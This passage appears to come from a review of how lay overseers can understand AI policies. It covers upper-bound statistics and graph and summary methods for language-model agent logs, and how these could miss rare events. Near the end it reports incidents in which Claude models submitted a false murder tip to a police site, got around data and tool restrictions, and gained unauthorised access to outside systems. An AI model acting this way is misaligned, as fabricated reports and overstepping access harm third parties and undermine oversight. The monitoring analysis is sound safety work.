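For a missing arrow, an engineer can print the highest risk that is still reasonably consistent with the log. If the risk per trial is p, the probability of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 500 crossings without a collision, the 95% upper bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. The true average of 0.2% is well within it. Warner and colleagues' 2,000 random runs without a collision give a bound of 0.15% per run, but only for the traffic situation and position errors they simulated.

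The bound is most useful when the dry and icy kerbs have separate boxes. A log of 500 crossings might contain 495 on dry ground and 5 on ice. The bound for the dry kerb is about 0.6%. The shortcut is inaccurate for only 5 crossings, so the bound for the icy kerb needs the exact formula, which gives 45%. A reader would see from this how little evidence there is about ice. If the kerbs shared a box, the diagram would show a bound of 0.6% for both, although the true risk on ice is 20%.

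Drawing every arrow that has never occurred would make the diagram unreadable, since 12 boxes allow 132 arrows between different boxes. An engineer could draw them only to harmful boxes, adding at most 11 if there is one kind of harm. Some will be false alarms, such as an arrow from the dry kerb marked "up to 0.6%" even though a collision from there is impossible. Reducing that bound to 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean crossings.

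The formula also assumes independent trials, so a thousand crossings in one mild winter are weak evidence about an icy one. If a diagram has many bounds, some may be too low by chance. For 20 arrows, printing 6/n instead of 3/n keeps the chance of any such error to about 5%.

An arrow with an upper bound should be more helpful than the vague "all other problems" branch in the fault-tree experiments, where people assigned too few failures to that branch. Readers of robot-team explanations coped well with the word "may", and Hertwig and colleagues' participants gave more weight to rare outcomes when they read the probabilities. But none of these experiments used an upper bound. A manager could read "up to 45%" as a forecast that nearly half of icy crossings will end in a collision, or dismiss it because the log shows none. Researchers could test this directly by giving some readers the bound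 alone and others the bound with the count used to calculate it, "0 collisions in 5 icy crossings", then asking both groups whether they would send the robot out in frost.

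## Diagrams and summaries of language-model agents at work

Most people without technical training who supervise a trained policy now supervise a language-model agent, which is far less tidy than a delivery robot. The agent is a program that writes text and uses tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a customer database. Developers first train its model to predict text and then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning. The result is a policy in the same sense as the robot's.

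### Why the methods for games do not fit

The state of a simple game is a short list of numbers or a single screen. A language-model agent's state includes its instructions, every step it has taken and every result it has received. This text grows with each step, so no state can occur twice in one run. The state also includes files and web pages, which other people may change while the agent works. A program that merged only identical states would therefore merge almost none of them.

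Topin and Veloso's program would need someone to describe all this in yes-or-no features. Both it and the program that picks HIGHLIGHTS clips would also need an expected reward for each state, which an ordinary log of messages and tool calls doesn't contain.

An agent usually has only a few tools, so some kind of diagram is possible. But it can enter any text into a tool, and the danger often comes from the text rather than the tool. For example, an agent can use the same "send" command to deliver an invoice or a libelous message.

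People can read the full logs of only a small number of runs. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) annotated 120 runs by hand, a total of 2,822 steps. A company whose agents complete thousands of runs a day needs something shorter than the full logs.

### Boxes named after the last tool

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, turn a log into a diagram in three steps:

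1. The program replaces each message with a short label, such as the name of the tool the agent used.
2. It puts all moments that follow the same label into one box. A run that goes from "search" to "edit" and back to "search" becomes a loop between two boxes.
3. It deletes any arrow that occurs only once in the whole log, unless that arrow is the only way out of its box.

Each diagram has one box for each label and one for the start. Diagrams made from twelve public collections of logs had 7 to 43 boxes. The diagram for SWE-agent, which repairs software, had 25, while an older method had produced 59,510 boxes when it reached its time limit.

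These diagrams fit ordinary behaviour well. In runs kept back for testing, at least 99.7% of steps on average followed an arrow. The diagrams are not exact, however, because earlier steps help predict the next one even when the current box is known. Cho and colleagues measured the remaining uncertainty about the next step in bits, where 0 means certainty and 1 is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Knowing only the current box left 0.93 bits on average across five collections, while the best method, which also used earlier steps, left 0.73.

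Separate diagrams of the successful and the failed SWE-agent runs differed considerably in structure. But the share of a run's steps that fitted the combined diagram did not help predict failure. More detailed figures did help, such as how often a run visited each box, how many errors occurred there and how unlikely its steps were. Given one failed and one successful run, a program using these figures ranked the failed one as riskier about 80% of the time for SWE-agent and 94% of the time for agents in a telecom customer-service test.

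An alarm for SWE-agent runs still in progress was less impressive. It caught 95.5% of the failing runs, and 85.9% of the runs it flagged failed. But 84.3% of all runs failed, so an alarm that went off every time would have scored slightly better on the measure that combines the first two percentages. Ranking unfinished runs by risk of failure did work better than chance.

In the customer-service tests, a single diagram built from the runs of four language models fitted each model's runs almost perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape such a diagram more than the model does. If a company replaced a careful model with a careless one, an overseer might therefore see the same boxes and arrows, with only the frequencies changed.

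In one of the main tests, another language model had to predict an agent's next action. It was right 27.6% of the time without a diagram, 52.2% with a description of the whole diagram, and 65.1% when it saw only the probabilities and common continuations from the current box. People might also do better with less information, but the experiment had no human participants.

### Steps grouped by purpose

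*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,000 runs in which two coding agents, each paired in turn with four language models, tried to fix 500 real software faults. Their graph of a run has a box for each distinct action, defined by the command and its target, so editing two files produces two boxes. Their program then sorts the boxes into three phases: finding the fault, changing the code and testing the change.

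The same command can serve different purposes. Running a test counts as finding the fault before the agent has changed the code, and as testing the change afterwards. Two of the researchers and a language model sorted the commands independently, and the two researchers settled any disagreements.

A run is also summarized as a short string of letters, with L for locating the fault, P for patching the code and V for validating the patch. Two agents that repaired the same fault produced L₅P₅LPV and L₆P, where the subscripts count consecutive steps in a phase. The second agent never tested its repair, but someone who looked only at the results would have rated the two equally.

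Failed runs generally had larger graphs with more loops. They often ended while the agent was still searching or editing, whereas successful runs almost always ended with a test. In one failed run, the agent tried to edit the same file 183 times, until it reached its spending limit. The language models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may fail differently.

The only sign of a fault in the string L₆P is a missing letter, which the theory of mental models predicts people will overlook. Liu, Chen and colleagues therefore used a program to compare the phases with the plan in the agent's instructions. In a further experiment, the program warned the agent during a run. On 86 problems where runs had repeatedly gone wrong, the warnings removed the detected faults in 94.1% of cases and raised the rate of successful repairs by 11.9% on average.

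To summarise many runs, the program looks for sequences of phases that occur in at least 30% of them. This is a sensible way to find an agent's usual strategy, but the summary cannot include something the agent does in only one run in 100.

### Other graphs and their readers

Other recent methods differ mainly in what they treat as the same step. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) puts steps in one box if they share a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model to read all the recorded conversations, write a list of labels such as "request confirmation", and assign one to each of the agent's replies. This handles free text well because replies that differ only in wording share a box, but it relies on the language model to distinguish those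 replies from ones that differ in more than wording.

*AgentTrails* (2026) draws how data passes between tools, because consecutive steps in a log may be unrelated and a late step may use a much earlier result. Suppose an office agent opens a confidential file and, 30 steps later, copies part of it into an email. A diagram of data flow would connect the two events, while a diagram of consecutive steps would have no arrow between them.

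*Graphectory Viewer* (2026) presents a browser tool that links the graphs of Liu, Chen and colleagues to the original logs, so a reader who is suspicious of a box in a graph can check what the agent did there. Like the more detailed diagrams that users could request from McCalmon and colleagues' program, the tool helps only people who already have a reason to look.

So far, mostly researchers, programs and the agents themselves have read these graphs. Neither Cho and colleagues, in their main experiments, nor Liu, Chen and colleagues, in their four research questions, measured what lay readers understand. Their results show that the graphs contain useful information about failures, but not that a shop owner or an office manager could find it.

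### A false tip to the police

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on rare actions by its Claude models. It groups the actions into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction on data, and getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

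On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) describes the model's instructions and quotes the tip it wrote. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". In the tip, the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description of the killer.

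The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

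### Whether a summary of usual behaviour would have shown it

A summary based on frequency would probably have omitted the false tip. This is an inference from how the methods work, not an experimental finding, and it assumes that such tips are very rare.

Whether the method of Cho and colleagues would reveal the tip depends on the labels. If every completed form is labelled "submit form", the tip shares a box with harmless searches and newsletter sign-ups. The diagram would show that the agent submits forms, which might have led a careful reader to ask whether it should, but it would not show that one form sent false information to the police. The step would not look improbable either, so an alarm for unusual steps would probably not go off.

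A narrower label, such as "submit police tip", would give the event its own box. The program never deletes boxes, but it would delete the arrow to this one if the event occurred only once and the agent usually did something else at that point. The reader would then see a box with no arrow leading to it.

Suppose an agent sends a false tip in one run in 100,000, and the log contains 100,000 independent runs. There is a 37% chance that the log contains no false tip and a 37% chance that it contains exactly one. The arrow survives only if there are at least two that follow the same step, which has a probability of no more than 26%. Cho and colleagues also give a formula for the number of runs needed to record every arrow at least once:

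N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

Here p is the probability that the rarest arrow occurs in a run, r is the number of arrows, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing at least one arrow. For SWE-agent's 51 arrows, with p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 693 runs are enough. If the rarest arrow occurs in one run in 100,000, the number rises to about 693,000.

The graphs of Liu, Chen and colleagues keep the target of each action, so a graph of this run could include a box with the police site's address. Someone would still have to open that graph, one of thousands. Any summary limited to patterns found in at least 30% of runs would omit the tip.

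*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts, or records of runs, found three of them. The scan relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed these. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, although many of the runs probably gave the model no opportunity to cause one. No summary of usual behaviour would include something that rare. The search found the incidents again because Anthropic had decided what kind of event to look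 for.

### Written summaries and what they leave out

The case for giving lay overseers a written summary instead of a graph is fairly strong. They can read it without learning any notation or the names of software commands. A summary can also include what an agent wrote and to whom, which a box labelled "submit form" leaves out. In the SySLLM study, most participants preferred text to video clips, although the text did not make them significantly more accurate.

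A language model that writes summaries can also select events by their meaning, which neither a count of arrows nor a 30% threshold can do. It might flag a murder tip from a computer program as alarming even if the tip occurred only once in a million runs.

A summary can leave out important behaviour because the summariser chooses what to mention. "The agent completed example tasks on public websites, including several contact forms" would be a true summary of runs that included the false tip. To catch the problem, the summariser has to recognise that the agent could not have witnessed anything. If it is a similar model to the agent, it may miss the problem for the same reason the agent sent the tip. Clips chosen using an agent's own value estimates have a comparable weakness.

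The summariser also has to read the run in which an event occurred. If it reads a random 1,000 of 100,000 runs, it has a 1% chance of seeing an event that occurred in only one of them. If it reads every run and then summarises its own summaries, the final summary will include the event only if every round of shortening keeps it.

Making a diagram also involves choices, especially when a language model writes the labels. But a rule such as "delete arrows that occur only once" is explicit, and an engineer can print it under the diagram. A written summary gives lay readers no such statement of what is missing, and a log of 100,000 runs is too long for them to check.

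An organisation could require the summariser to list certain actions however rarely they occur, much as an engineer can give each kind of harm its own box in a diagram. For the web-page tests, the rule might have been to list every form the agent sent to an outside organisation, grouped by recipient. A program could compile much of this list from the logs. The list would probably be long, but an overseer could understand a line reading "police department: 1" without technical training.
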